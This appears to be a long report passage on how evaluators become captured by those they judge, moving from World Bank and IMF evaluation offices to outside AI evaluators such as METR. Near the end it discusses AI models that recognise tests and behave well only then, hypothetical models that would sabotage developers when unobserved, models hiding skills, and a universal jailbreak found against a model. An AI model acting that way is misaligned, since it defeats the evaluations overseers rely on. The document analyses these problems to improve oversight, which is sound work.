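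If the office does choose to evaluate water projects, the evaluated body may already have settled much of the method. The World Bank's evaluators and its operational staff rate projects under shared guidelines, mainly by checking whether a project achieved its original objectives. A team that promised 200 wells is therefore judged largely on whether it delivered them. Evaluators also consider whether the objectives were relevant, which should catch the most trivial ones. The shared method makes the two sets of ratings comparable. But *Behind the Mirror* (2016), a study of the Bank's self-evaluation by its own evaluation office, concluded that the guidelines gave too little attention to unintended consequences and to the views of the people a project was meant to help.

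Evaluators and program managers negotiate over the wording of the draft report. For example, the evaluators might write that managers "disregarded" early reports of pump failures. The managers object, and the evaluators offer "did not act on". The managers then suggest "could have made greater use of", and the evaluators accept because both sides are tired of negotiating. The final wording is true, but a reader can no longer tell that the managers did anything wrong.

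Ratings are easier to soften than words because raising a rating by one step can change how a whole project is judged. The World Bank uses a six-point scale, but most people look only at whether a project was rated "moderately satisfactory" or higher. Many projects are close to that line. Giving one of them the benefit of the doubt is reasonable, but an evaluator who always does so will produce ratings that are too high.

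After a few years of these arguments, an evaluator may stop writing sentences she expects to be cut. Managers then have nothing to object to and relations improve, so an office can be most thoroughly captured when it reports the least conflict. Some institutions encourage this self-censorship through the way they assess their evaluators. Narayanan and Ling, a World Bank evaluation officer and a president of the European Evaluation Society writing in a personal capacity, describe evaluation managers at international finance institutions whose annual performance reviews draw on feedback from the people they evaluate. They think this rewards evaluation managers for agreeing more than they should. They offer no figures, but the incentive is obvious, and it adds to the one created by the hope of a later job in the departments under review.

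### Evaluators who felt pressure

Much of the direct evidence comes from evaluators' own accounts. *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) surveyed a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, and 37 percent replied. Of the respondents, 42 percent had felt pressure from an important stakeholder to misrepresent findings, and 70 percent of that group had felt it more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look better than the evaluator thought they were. In nearly 40 percent of the episodes, the evaluator believed the stakeholder knew that the request was for misrepresentation.

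People with a bad experience to report were probably more likely to reply, so 42 percent may be too high. But even if nobody who ignored the survey had ever felt such pressure, the figure for the whole sample would still be about one in six.

Respondents thought the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16 percent of episodes. Evaluators seem to resist most open pressure, or at least believe they do. The true figure could be higher, since few people like to think they gave in, and the survey couldn't count findings that evaluators had softened before anyone else saw them.

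Swiss evaluators gave similar answers. Pleger and Sager (2016), in *‚Don’t tell me cause it hurts‘*, found that about half of their respondents had experienced pressure, 90 percent of them more than once. Sixty percent, presumably of the same half, had been asked to distort their results. Pressure was more common in evaluations that judged a finished programme than in those meant to plan or improve one. In Germany, 49 percent of the evaluators who had felt pressure had felt it in more than one evaluation, according to Social Science Space. These surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't be used to rank countries. But in all of them, and in a British survey, attempts to influence evaluators came most often from whoever had hired them. Fabra-Mata, an adviser at Norwegian Church Aid, likewise warns charities and their donors against treating an outside consultant as independent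 by definition.

Researchers know much less about the people who hire evaluators. Schmidli and colleagues collected more than 55,000 email addresses of possible American clients and got 62 usable responses. Experienced clients, and those who knew the profession's standards, were more likely to report trying to improve an evaluation. Clients dissatisfied with an evaluation were more likely to try to influence it in potentially harmful ways. These findings are plausible, but 62 responses from more than 55,000 addresses can't represent American clients as a whole.

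*Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group, 2013) surveyed 205 academics who had recently completed commissioned research for the British government. Of these, 52 percent had been asked for significant changes to their drafts, meaning changes to the interpretation of findings or the weight given to them. Pressure at that stage made no difference to how supportive the final reports were of government policy. However, reports were substantially more likely to be supportive when officials had helped to set the research questions. Among academics who set the questions themselves, only 23 percent wrote a broadly supportive report.

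Officials may have taken more interest in the questions when they already had a policy that worked, so their involvement may not have caused the favourable findings. The academics were also reporting on their own integrity. Still, the result suggests that rules about draft reports, which get the most attention, protect evaluators at a stage when they can already protect themselves fairly well. Evaluators who are told to change a finding know that something is wrong, but they may answer a narrow question without seeing a problem.

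### Who controls the UN's evaluators

Whoever controls an evaluation office's agenda can steer its questions. Eckhard and Jankauskas (2019), in *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*, compared 24 organisations in the UN system. For each, they worked out whether the member states or the administration, meaning the organisation's own officials, had the better opportunity to influence evaluations. They looked at four things:

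- who approves the evaluators' programme of work
- who controls their budget and the appointment of their head
- who can get involved with a report before it is final
- who can easily approach the evaluators informally

The administration had the advantage in 14 organisations, member states had it in eight, and two were evenly balanced. The administration controlled the agenda in 15 organisations and the budget in 20. Member states controlled all four resources at the UN Development Programme and the UN Population Fund. The UN's refugee agency and its maritime organisation were at the other extreme, with the administration dominant.

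The study measures opportunities to influence evaluators, which officials may not use. Its data describe the UN in 2014, and some of the measures are crude. For example, Eckhard and Jankauskas assumed that member states could easily approach evaluators in a separate unit, but that management had the advantage if the evaluators shared an office with auditors or another department. Member states can also capture an evaluator, since many of them have programmes to defend.

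Formal control may matter less than these numbers suggest. A computer analysis of more than 1,000 evaluation reports from international organisations found no systematic difference in wording between offices controlled by senior management and those controlled by member states. But reports commissioned by operating units were more positive, on average, than those from central evaluation offices. Operating units may prefer to commission evaluations of programmes that are going well, and positive wording may just be courtesy. Even so, the evidence fits the surveys. The greatest risk seems to come from letting the people who run a programme hire its evaluator. Moving control of a central office from management to the board may help less than its supporters hope.

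### What influences World Bank ratings

Researchers need many verdicts on similar projects to tell whether influence changes a verdict, because self-reports and organisation charts can't show this. The World Bank has published such verdicts since 2011. In *What influences World Bank project evaluations?*, Kilby and Michaelowa (2016) used these verdicts to study the field reports on single projects that the Bank's evaluation office wrote until 2026. They asked how the office chose projects to visit, how long its reports took, and what affected the ratings.

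The office's choice of projects reflects rather well on it. Among 5,155 projects, those with a satisfactory first rating were about 48 percent more likely to be chosen at any given time than those with an unsatisfactory one. Projects with a poor-quality completion report were about twice as likely to be chosen as those with a good one. An office looking for safe topics would probably have avoided projects whose ratings could fall or whose paperwork looked suspicious. A country's political importance did not make a visit less likely on any of the measures used.

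The office's evaluators were more likely to visit a project, and to visit sooner, if the country attracted many tourists. Projects in countries with twice as many tourists were roughly 11 percent more likely to be selected. The evaluators also preferred democracies with well-established governments. This biases the selection, but it isn't capture, because it serves the evaluators' comfort more than the Bank's interests.

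The timing of the reports looks more suspicious. A report that changed a project's rating took about a year longer to appear than one that confirmed it, perhaps because the office checked it more carefully. But if the borrowing country had recently held a seat on the Bank's Executive Board, the delay for a downgrade was about twice as long, while an upgrade came out faster than a report with no change. Either Board members, who are supposed to protect the office from management, were able to delay downgrades of their own countries' projects, or someone at the Bank did it for them. Kilby and Michaelowa found no sign that a Board seat changed the ratings themselves.

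Kilby and Michaelowa did find that another kind of seat, a two-year one on the UN Security Council, was associated with better ratings. Ten countries hold these seats at a time, and their votes are valuable to the great powers. Among projects with the same first rating, the chance of a satisfactory rating was 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points higher if the country was on the Council when the field report came out. For the countries that owed the Bank most, it was 13 to 15 points higher. Having been on the Council earlier, when the Bank approved the project, made no difference.

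If this is favouritism, the motive is fairly clear. In *Strategic Evaluations*, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) make a similar argument about countries that helped found a Chinese-led rival to the World Bank. They suggest that a positive evaluation is a convenient favour because it is subtle and brings the borrower some benefits.

The Security Council result is uncertain for two reasons. First, Kilby and Michaelowa tested seven measures of political importance, including American aid and votes with the United States at the UN, and only Council membership was clearly linked to ratings. Seven unrelated tests have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Second, they left out fiscal year 2002, when Council members' projects did unusually badly. But the result held up when they controlled for many other characteristics of the projects and countries, and earlier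 research had already linked geopolitics to the Bank's lending. They think the United States or other rich countries probably applied pressure indirectly, but nobody has observed this pressure. The study is decent evidence of a modest bias in a small group of ratings, in an office that had most of the formal protections an evaluator could want.

### When the gap between ratings shrinks

A simpler measure of an evaluator's toughness is how often it disagrees with the people it evaluates. Suppose 100 projects close in a year and their teams rate 80 of them satisfactory. The evaluation office then validates the ratings, lowering ten projects to unsatisfactory and raising two to satisfactory, which leaves 72 satisfactory. The gap between the self-ratings and the validated ratings is eight percentage points. Suppose also that five years later the gap has fallen to three points.

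Managers may announce that their staff have become more honest. A critic may reply that the evaluators have gone soft. Both could be wrong.

| What changed over the five years | Rated satisfactory by teams | Satisfactory after validation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams judge their own projects more honestly | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Managers tell teams to claim less, so as to avoid downgrades | 75 | 72 | 3 |
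| Validators give teams the benefit of the doubt | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| Teams get better at keeping bad news out of the file | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| Teams collect better proof of results they really achieved | 80 | 77 | 3 |

The gap alone can't distinguish these cases. The number of projects rated satisfactory after validation helps a little, since it rises if validators become more lenient and stays the same if teams become more honest. But it also rises if teams hide more problems, if they support more of their claims with evidence, or if the projects improve.

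*Behind the Mirror*, a report by the Bank's evaluation office, found signs of several of these behaviours. It drew on interviews with 110 managers and staff, workshops and project data. Managers closely watched the gap between teams' ratings and the evaluators', and some advised staff writing completion reports to choose a lower rating than the team thought right, so that the evaluators wouldn't downgrade it. Staff also described "gaming the system" by leaving out critical issues or selecting evidence to defend a rating. One said that team leaders had to watch their wording because the evaluators might take a line and "spin it". Of the 41 people who discussed rewards, 31 said that staff gained nothing from fixing a troubled project or evaluating one honestly.

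Weak evidence was a factor in 70 percent of downgrades, so a downgrade may mean that a project failed, or only that the team couldn't prove it had succeeded. Better records would shrink the gap even if no one became more honest or more lenient.

The interviews can't show how common each behaviour was, and frustrated staff may have exaggerated. The office was also studying a system it had helped design, though it accepted a share of the blame. It still had good reason to defend validation, which seems to have been much better than no check, even though it was imperfect. For the Bank's research and advice, which the office didn't validate, teams reported that 92 percent of products had satisfactorily achieved their objectives, and World Bank evaluators considered some of those ratings unrealistically high.

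An evaluation office can find out what a shrinking gap means by visiting some of the projects. In Kilby and Michaelowa's figures, field reports lowered 14.6 percent of the satisfactory ratings they examined to unsatisfactory and raised 15.4 percent of the unsatisfactory ones. Since the mid-1990s, most of the earlier ratings had already been through a desk review. At those rates, visits to all 100 projects in the example would lower about ten or eleven of the 72 satisfactory ratings and raise about four of the 28 others, leaving roughly 66 satisfactory. This is only an illustration, because the office didn't choose its visits at random.

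Visiting projects chosen at random would be a better test of the validators. If they had become more lenient, or the teams were hiding more, visits would overturn more "satisfactory" ratings than before. A field report took about six weeks of staff time in 2011, so 20 a year would take about 120 weeks, which an office of 119 people could probably spare. Twenty projects are too few to reveal a small change in one year, but the results could be combined over several years. The cluster evaluations that replaced the Bank's field reports could serve the same purpose if the office picked some of the projects at random.

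### The IMF's failure to see the crisis coming

Despite the evidence so far, an evaluator paid by the body it judges does not always soften its criticism. The strongest example is a 2011 report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office on the Fund's performance before the global financial crisis. Watching the world economy for dangers is one of the Fund's main jobs. The office studied the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 and concluded that the Fund had given few clear warnings and had remained optimistic almost until the crisis began.

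The office blamed a high degree of "groupthink" among the Fund's economists, who found it hard to believe that a large rich country could have a major financial crisis. The Fund had admired the light regulation of banks in the United States and Britain, and had recommended similar approaches to other countries. It had noted that Iceland's banks had grown to many times the size of the country's economy, but had not treated this as an urgent danger. Its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had warned in 2005 that financial innovation might be making the world riskier, but his warning had little effect on the Fund's main reports.

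The office also described in the Fund many of the habits that people worry about in evaluators. It accused the Fund of "intellectual capture", saying that staff had been too impressed by the expertise of the central banks and regulators they were meant to assess, and had accepted too much of what they were told. It said some had held back because they doubted the Fund would support them if they criticised its largest member governments.

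A thoroughly captured office wouldn't have published this report, which criticised the Fund's staff, managers and Board, and implied that some of the governments represented on the Board had been too powerful to question. The rules on the director's term and later jobs probably made such criticism easier.

But 2011 was also a relatively safe time to criticize the Fund harshly. By then it was widely known that the Fund had missed the crisis, so a gentle report would have embarrassed the office more than a harsh one. Rodrigo de Rato, the managing director for most of the period under review, had left in 2007, and his successor could accept the criticism without admitting a mistake of his own. The report is strong evidence that the office could condemn a famous failure, but weaker evidence that it would have raised the alarm in 2006, when its rules kept it away from current operations and few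 people at the Fund wanted to hear a warning.

### METR's four-company pilot

Outside AI evaluators haven't yet published enough verdicts for a study like Kilby and Michaelowa's. The best evidence about the pressures on them is what they disclose themselves, and METR has disclosed a good deal about its first joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential information METR could use in public, and METR wrote the *Frontier Risk Report*. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

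Because the companies had no veto, they had little opportunity to negotiate the report's wording, but they had more influence over what went into it.

The most important concession was silent exit, the option to withdraw partway through without METR telling the public. There is no sign that any company used it, but readers can't rule out that a fifth company joined and left, and the company with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to leave. In the World Bank example, 72 of 100 projects were satisfactory after validation. If teams could quietly withdraw ten of the failures, the success rate would rise from 72 to 80 percent even though every rating was accurate. Silent exit can also affect how the remaining companies are evaluated, because an evaluator who knows that a participant may leave has a reason to keep it happy.

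The companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR explicitly mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It assured readers that, except where the report said otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. That assurance is useful, but a captured evaluator would be likely to misjudge what is important. METR's later assessment of Anthropic used a better method, a table of redacted topics, which lets readers form their own view of what was missing.

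METR's decision to leave out some weak but unflattering claims is harder to judge, since any careful editor would cut a weak claim. If METR was equally strict with claims that made the companies look good, it was just being rigorous. But if it cut weak criticism and kept weak praise, the report would favour the companies even though every sentence in it was sound. METR linked the omissions to its need for good relations with the companies, which suggests that it may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard.

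METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. It could judge the risk from AI agents inside the companies without ranking them, and a company that expected to come last might have refused to take part. But regulators and customers would learn a lot from a comparison, and a company near the bottom would have a reason to improve. Leaving it out also limited what readers could conclude about any one company.

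There is no good reason to doubt that METR sincerely stands by its conclusions, but captured evaluators usually believe what they write, so sincerity doesn't rule out capture. The conclusions could be right even if the report is too favorable to the companies, because the concessions METR describes are mostly omissions. METR says that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

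METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In any later round, it should name the participating companies at the start and announce if one leaves. Some companies might then decline to join, but readers would know which companies had joined. METR should also keep a list of every claim it drops for lack of evidence or relevance, and publish how many were flattering and how many were not. Dropping 20 unflattering claims and two flattering ones wouldn't prove bias, because there might have been more weak criticisms than weak compliments. But METR would have to explain the difference, and someone outside the team could check the list.

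## How outsiders can tell whether an evaluator is credible

An evaluator is credible if people have good reason to believe its findings. Even if METR published a count of every claim it dropped, for example, readers would still have to decide how far to trust its reasons for dropping them. Credibility differs from reputation, which is the trust people actually give. A famous firm may keep its reputation for years after it stops deserving it, and people may not yet trust a new team that is already credible.

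Credibility also differs from independence. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Meta-Evaluation of IEG Evaluations* quotes a 2019 World Bank Group document that grounds credibility in expertise, objectivity, transparency and rigorous methods, and calls independence a prerequisite. That is slightly too strong, because readers can sometimes check the evidence themselves. Suppose the contractor who drilled the village wells reports that 40 pumps have broken and publishes each one's location. The contractor wants more work from the Bank, but anyone can go and look at the pumps. An independent office could visit only villages near a paved road and wrongly conclude that nearly all the pumps work. Independence matters most when readers can't check the evidence, because they then have to rely on the evaluator's motives and judgement.

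### What an outsider can inspect

Outsiders can learn a good deal about an evaluator without seeing confidential files. They can first check whether its team is competent. A team that tests whether a model can hack into networks should include people who have done it themselves, and a team that evaluates water projects should include someone who understands pumps.

When evaluators publish their methods, a careful reader can see what they did and what they skipped without any inside access. For example, the Independent Evaluation Group's study of its own methods found that its reports often judged effectiveness from project indicators instead of analysing causes. Such a report on a well-building project might show that childhood illness fell after the wells opened, without showing that the wells were the reason.

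If the evaluators publish their evidence, readers can test other interpretations of it. They can also see how many interviews the conclusion depends on, and whether the evaluators left out any that didn't fit it.

It is also a good sign when an evaluator admits its errors and limits. An office that has published a hundred reports without correcting any is either extraordinarily careful or not checking for mistakes. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR told readers not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them had consisted of informal pilots. An evaluator gives up some prestige when it turns down undeserved credit, so doing this is better evidence of honesty than promising to be rigorous.

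Outsiders can check an evaluator's past claims against what happened later, as long as the claims were specific. "Half these pumps will fail within five years unless the ministry pays for repairs" could be proved wrong, while "sustainability remains a concern" is too vague to test. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is specific enough for later data to contradict.

### Four panels at the IMF

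Most readers don't have time to check an evaluator's credibility themselves, so aid agencies hire people to do it for them. The IMF's Executive Board has commissioned four outside evaluations of its Independent Evaluation Office, each by a panel of three.

The Board chooses the panel and sets its terms. The IMF's *The Terms of Reference for the Panel* (2023) let the most recent panel interview staff, managers and directors without restriction and see all relevant documents. But the Fund owned the report, only the Fund could publish it, and the Board could end the engagement for any reason. Staff, managers, directors and the evaluation office could all comment on the draft, though the panel decided what to change.

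On paper, the Board has the same kind of approval right that makes AI developers' contracts worrying. But the terms include a "strong presumption" in favour of publication, and the Fund has published all four reports, though it was slow to release the first. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Committee questions independence of IMF’s evaluation arm* (2006), the panel submitted that report in March 2006, but the Fund didn't release it until June, after completing its annual review of Argentina. In the report, the panel warned that the Board and management might have undue influence on the office.

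The panels' members have had increasingly close ties to the Board. The IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 13/40* (2013) describes the backgrounds of the 2013 panel's members, and the Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* describes those of the 2018 panel's members.

| Panel | Members | Ties to the Fund's governing bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Karin Lissakers, Ishrat Husain, Ngaire Woods | Lissakers was a former executive director |
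| 2013 | José Antonio Ocampo, Stephen Pickford, Cyrus Rustomjee | Pickford and Rustomjee were former executive directors |
| 2018 | Donald Kaberuka, Chia Der Jiun, Pernilla Meyersson | All three were former executive directors, alternates or governors |
| 2024 | Pablo García-Silva, Daouda Sembene, Zhongxia Jin | All three were former executive directors who had served on the Board's Evaluation Committee |

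The Bretton Woods Project mentioned the backgrounds of the 2018 panel's members but criticized the narrow range of people the panel consulted. Of the 15 governments it consulted, one was African and the rest belonged to the G20 group of large economies. Mark Perera of Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, counted only one civil society critic among 23 external interviewees.

Former directors may also be reluctant to criticise a Board they once sat on, and this concern is greatest for the 2024 panel. It reviewed the years 2019 to 2023, and Jin had been on the Board until May 2022. He had also chaired the Evaluation Committee at some point in his seven years there. The panel examined how well the Board dealt with the evaluation office's work, among other subjects, so Jin was partly judging himself and his recent colleagues. Sembene had once worked at the office. The Evaluation Cooperation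 Group's template would bar an evaluator from assessing a programme she had helped to run, and it is hard to see why the rule should be looser for people who review an evaluation office.

Former directors know how the Board works and which documents to ask for, and they don't always go easy on it. The 2018 panel, made up entirely of people with such ties, was blunt about the office's lack of influence and partly blamed the Board. The ties justify adding an outsider to the next panel, but they are a weak reason to dismiss what earlier panels found.

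### What the panels found and what they missed

The panels relied heavily on asking people for their opinions, which varied with who was asked. In surveys for García-Silva and colleagues, over 90 percent of country representatives said the evaluation office succeeded in supporting the Board's oversight of the Fund, but fewer than half of the external respondents agreed. The external respondents came from a list of 400 contacts that the office had supplied. Response rates across the surveys were around 10 to 15 percent, so the list would have produced 40 to 60 replies. All of these would have come from people the office already knew, and a less friendly list might have produced a lower score.

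The 2018 panel also relied on data from the office it was judging. Kaberuka and colleagues ran their own survey of governments and directors, but they took staff views from a survey the office had carried out in 2017. The results of that survey were unflattering, so there is no sign that the office had slanted it.

Comparing staff surveys over time can reveal a change in how independent an office seems. About 60 percent of the staff who answered in 2023 considered the office independent or very independent, down about 20 percentage points from 2017. García-Silva and colleagues reported the fall in a footnote, but wrote in the main text that staff's broadly positive view hadn't markedly changed. Because so few staff replied, part of the fall may be noise, but it deserved more attention than a footnote.

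Through its access to the office, the panel found that the office had no written records of the discussions that produced its list of possible topics, or of why it chose some and rejected others. No reader of the office's reports could have known this. Over 80 percent of staff respondents thought management and the Fund's strategy department had at least some influence on the choice of topics. Nobody can tell from this whether managers had ever steered the office away from an awkward subject.

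The panel wanted the office to publish its criteria and explain each choice of topic. According to the IMF's account of the discussion (2024), directors broadly supported a more structured and transparent process, though some saw no need for explicit criteria. Publishing the rejected topics as well would help most, because readers could see what the office might have evaluated instead.

García-Silva and colleagues didn't assess the recommendations of particular evaluations because they considered this outside their task. This leaves a large gap, since a panel can learn that directors trust the office, its staff are well qualified and its rules are sound without learning whether its reports are right.

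### The World Bank's review and reviews by peers

The World Bank's evaluation office has had three external reviews, in 2004, 2015 and 2022. The 2015 panel found that the office met the accepted standards of independence but interpreted them in a way that led to isolation. According to the World Bank, the panel also found that earlier reviews had identified most of the office's weaknesses, and that nobody had carried out their recommendations. The panel asked for a review every five years, but the next one came seven years later.

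The 2022 panel consisted of a former executive director, a former senior World Bank economist and an evaluation specialist from outside the Bank. It had 180 expert days, less than one person's working year, to assess an office that publishes dozens of studies. According to the World Bank report, the panel interviewed 127 people and systematically analysed 40 documents, but it couldn't determine whether the office had the right staff and methods for the rapid studies that the Board increasingly wanted. A newspaper reader, with far less access, is unlikely to be able to judge an evaluator's competence.

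To prepare for the review, the office had commissioned a separate study of its methods. The study listed the methods used in every evaluation the office published between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, the study then examined eight of those evaluations against seven attributes of clarity and rigour. It found that the methods generally suited the questions. But the assessors worked from the reports and planning papers, so they could judge whether interviews were a sensible method, but not whether the evaluators had summarised them fairly.

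Evaluation offices review one another. The United Nations Evaluation Group and the OECD's evaluation network set up a peer review system in 2004, and UNEG (2021) counts 14 reviews of UN offices since 2013. Each review panel chooses the issues together with the office under review. *Peer Review of Evaluation Functions in Ireland, Switzerland and Finland*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, describes a joint exercise in which the heads of four evaluation units examined policies, planning, staffing and follow-up.

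Peer reviewers with evaluation experience know to ask why a report took two years or who suggested the sample. But a reviewer may be lenient if she expects the people she is reviewing to review her next, and an office that helps choose the issues for review can steer the panel away from its own worst problem.

Reviews like these are good for finding missing rules, poor records and staff who have stopped reading the reports. They are much less likely to reveal that an office follows every rule and still reaches the wrong answer. To check for this, a panel could choose one finished evaluation at random, give its interview notes and data to a second team, and see whether that team reaches similar conclusions. A panel with 180 days might have time to do this only once, but that would be enough to make evaluators keep their notes in order.

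### Cotra's case for public evidence

A second team of aid evaluators would at least know how to judge a water project, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to judge whether a model might escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI companies is therefore premature.

She argues first that the companies' own safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. No company's claims cover all the important questions either, so auditors have no standard to audit against. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

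Cotra concludes that outside evaluators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence in many ways, and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

She expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents because sharing them privately is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. And everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies they evaluated.

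The third benefit matters most for credibility. Suppose two evaluators visit the same company and both report that the risk is low, but one has read 2,000 records of a model's behaviour and the other has read none. If they publish only their conclusions, readers can't tell which evaluator checked the records.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes generating facts about a company from analysing evidence. The two take different skills, and one organisation needn't do both. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders redo the analysis, but they still depend on whoever collected the facts. If an evaluator saw only the records that a company selected, outsiders who study those records could make the same mistake as the evaluator.

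### The reply that some evidence should stay private

Some evidence could help people do harm if published, such as a report showing exactly how a model helped to design a pathogen. A few tests of this kind also draw on classified information. Other evidence is commercially valuable. Anthropic gave both safety and competition as reasons for removing material from METR's November assessment.

The dispute is partly about competitors learning from what evaluators publish, which Cotra wants and Anthropic fears. Both can be right, because a method for monitoring AI agents makes the industry safer when it spreads, while a method for training models faster may make it more dangerous. A company that wants to withhold something should have to say whether sharing it would make the industry safer or more dangerous.

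*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs privacy for both developers and evaluators, and that existing methods protect evaluators especially poorly. A developer that learns a test's questions can train its next model on them, which is why Epoch AI kept most of its FrontierMath problems from the public.

Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which she helped write, explained its methods but left out the prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. That is a reasonable standard for any report, and METR's heavily redacted November assessment doesn't meet it.

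*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Robert Trager of Oxford University, and colleagues, describes a compromise in which companies would publish a report on their own evaluations with the sensitive parts removed, and could also have to give public bodies a fuller version. The same arrangement would suit outside evaluators, as long as the officials who read the full version said publicly whether the removed parts mattered.

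### When a model recognises the test

Even when an evaluator is completely open, its test can't show how a model behaves elsewhere if the model recognised that it was being tested. The model may have behaved well only for the test.

Suppose ten of 100 models would sabotage their developer's work if they thought nobody was watching. A good test that no model can recognise catches nine of the ten. One of the 91 models that pass is dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous.

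Now suppose that each dangerous model has an 80 percent chance of recognising the test, and behaves well whenever it does. The test will catch only about two of the ten dangerous models. About 98 models will pass, eight of them dangerous, so a model that passes has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous. That is only slightly below the 10 percent risk before testing, whereas passing the first test cut the risk to 1 percent.

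Harmless models may recognise the test as often as harmful ones, so recognition isn't evidence of bad intentions. Bad behaviour is still informative, although a model that mistakes the scenario for a game might do things it would never do in a real situation.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a model that fails a task may have held back. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which people prompted or trained models to hide particular skills or hit a chosen score. The 2024 paper also suggests that the danger from people misusing a model may be easier to evaluate than the danger from a misaligned model, which may be impossible to evaluate.

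A credible evaluator should publish how often the model seemed to recognise the test, how the evaluator measured this, and how the model behaved in the runs where it didn't seem to recognise the test. Even those runs aren't reliable evidence, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Publishing the scenarios makes the problem worse, since developers train new models on text from the internet. Evaluators could keep scenarios private while they are in use and publish them once retired, so that outsiders can judge the quality of the tests, though a year or two late.

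### Standards and accreditation

Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to consider accrediting AI evaluators. Accreditation would be an official endorsement, not a licence, so an evaluator could still work without it. An applicant might have to let reviewers examine its internal governance and show that it follows certain standards.

The memo is mainly about who should develop each test. It starts with who is able to, given the expertise, secrecy and model access the test requires, and then covers who is suitable. Government institutes should build tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because that work may need classified information. To study whether a model helps novices with information that is already public, governments could pay several outside organisations, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests.

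The companies have an obvious conflict of interest, so for them the memo adds the question of whether a public body could detect a test that didn't work, and how long that would take. This is the right question, and it also applies to the contractor's list of broken pumps. It is reasonable for a company to write a test only if others can check its quality rather than having to take it on trust.

The memo's contributors include people from Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, organisations that might receive or grant accreditation. These contributors are also among the few people who know the work. The memo doesn't claim that they all agree with every point.

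Accreditation is harder to reconcile with Cotra's argument. If nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk that a model escapes control, an accrediting body can't certify that an evaluator uses one. Approving a test anyway may even do harm, because evaluators would keep using it after models had learned to recognise it. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly argue that official guidelines could discourage evaluators from experimenting if they are too specific.

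An accrediting body could still check whether evaluators protect secrets, disclose conflicts of interest, keep their records and correct their mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats protecting secrets as part of an evaluator's job. The accrediting body would have to look beyond forms like the AEF-1 checklist, which can miss that an evaluator is discussing a job with the developer.

This kind of accreditation would show that an evaluator was careful and honest, but not that its tests worked. To check the tests, members of the AI Evaluator Forum could repeat samples of one another's work, as a second team could with an aid evaluation. Because the members know one another well and some have worked together, someone from outside the field should choose the samples and publish the results.

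## What carries over to AI, and four possible designs

Having an outsider choose which tests a second team repeats could be equally useful at the World Bank and in AI. Other safeguards may be harder to transfer. The World Bank bars its head of evaluation from taking later jobs at the Bank, which works because a Board above the managers can enforce the ban. An AI developer may have nobody above its managers who could enforce one.

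### The argument from aid to AI

People who want AI to copy the aid agencies' safeguards are relying on an argument like this one:

1. Outside AI evaluators depend on developers in much the same ways that aid evaluators depend on aid agencies.
2. Certain safeguards, such as a single term for the head of the office and a budget that management can't cut, made this dependence less harmful in aid.
3. The conditions those safeguards needed already exist in AI, or someone could create them.
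4. So AI evaluators should have similar safeguards.

The claim about dependence also applies to AI, even for evaluators who take no money from developers. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Safeguard testers need a particular version of a model at a particular moment, and only the developer can supply it. Delay matters less to a World Bank reviewer, who can wait a month for a missing file and still write a useful report.

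In one respect, AI evaluators depend less than aid evaluation offices on any single organization they evaluate. The World Bank's office evaluates only the World Bank Group, whereas METR works with several developers and would still have work if one of them shut it out.

The evidence that the safeguards worked is mixed, and nobody has tested aid evaluators in an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The evidence is strongest for stopping the people who run a programme from hiring its evaluator, and weaker for putting a board, rather than senior management, in control.

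Follow-up procedures have a middling record. In 2017 Ruben Lamdany, deputy director of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, told campaign groups that the Board had endorsed 85 percent of the office's recommendations. About a quarter of those had led to enough action to close the matter, another quarter had led to little or none, and the rest fell in between. Some of the successes might have happened anyway, but there might have been fewer without a follow-up procedure.

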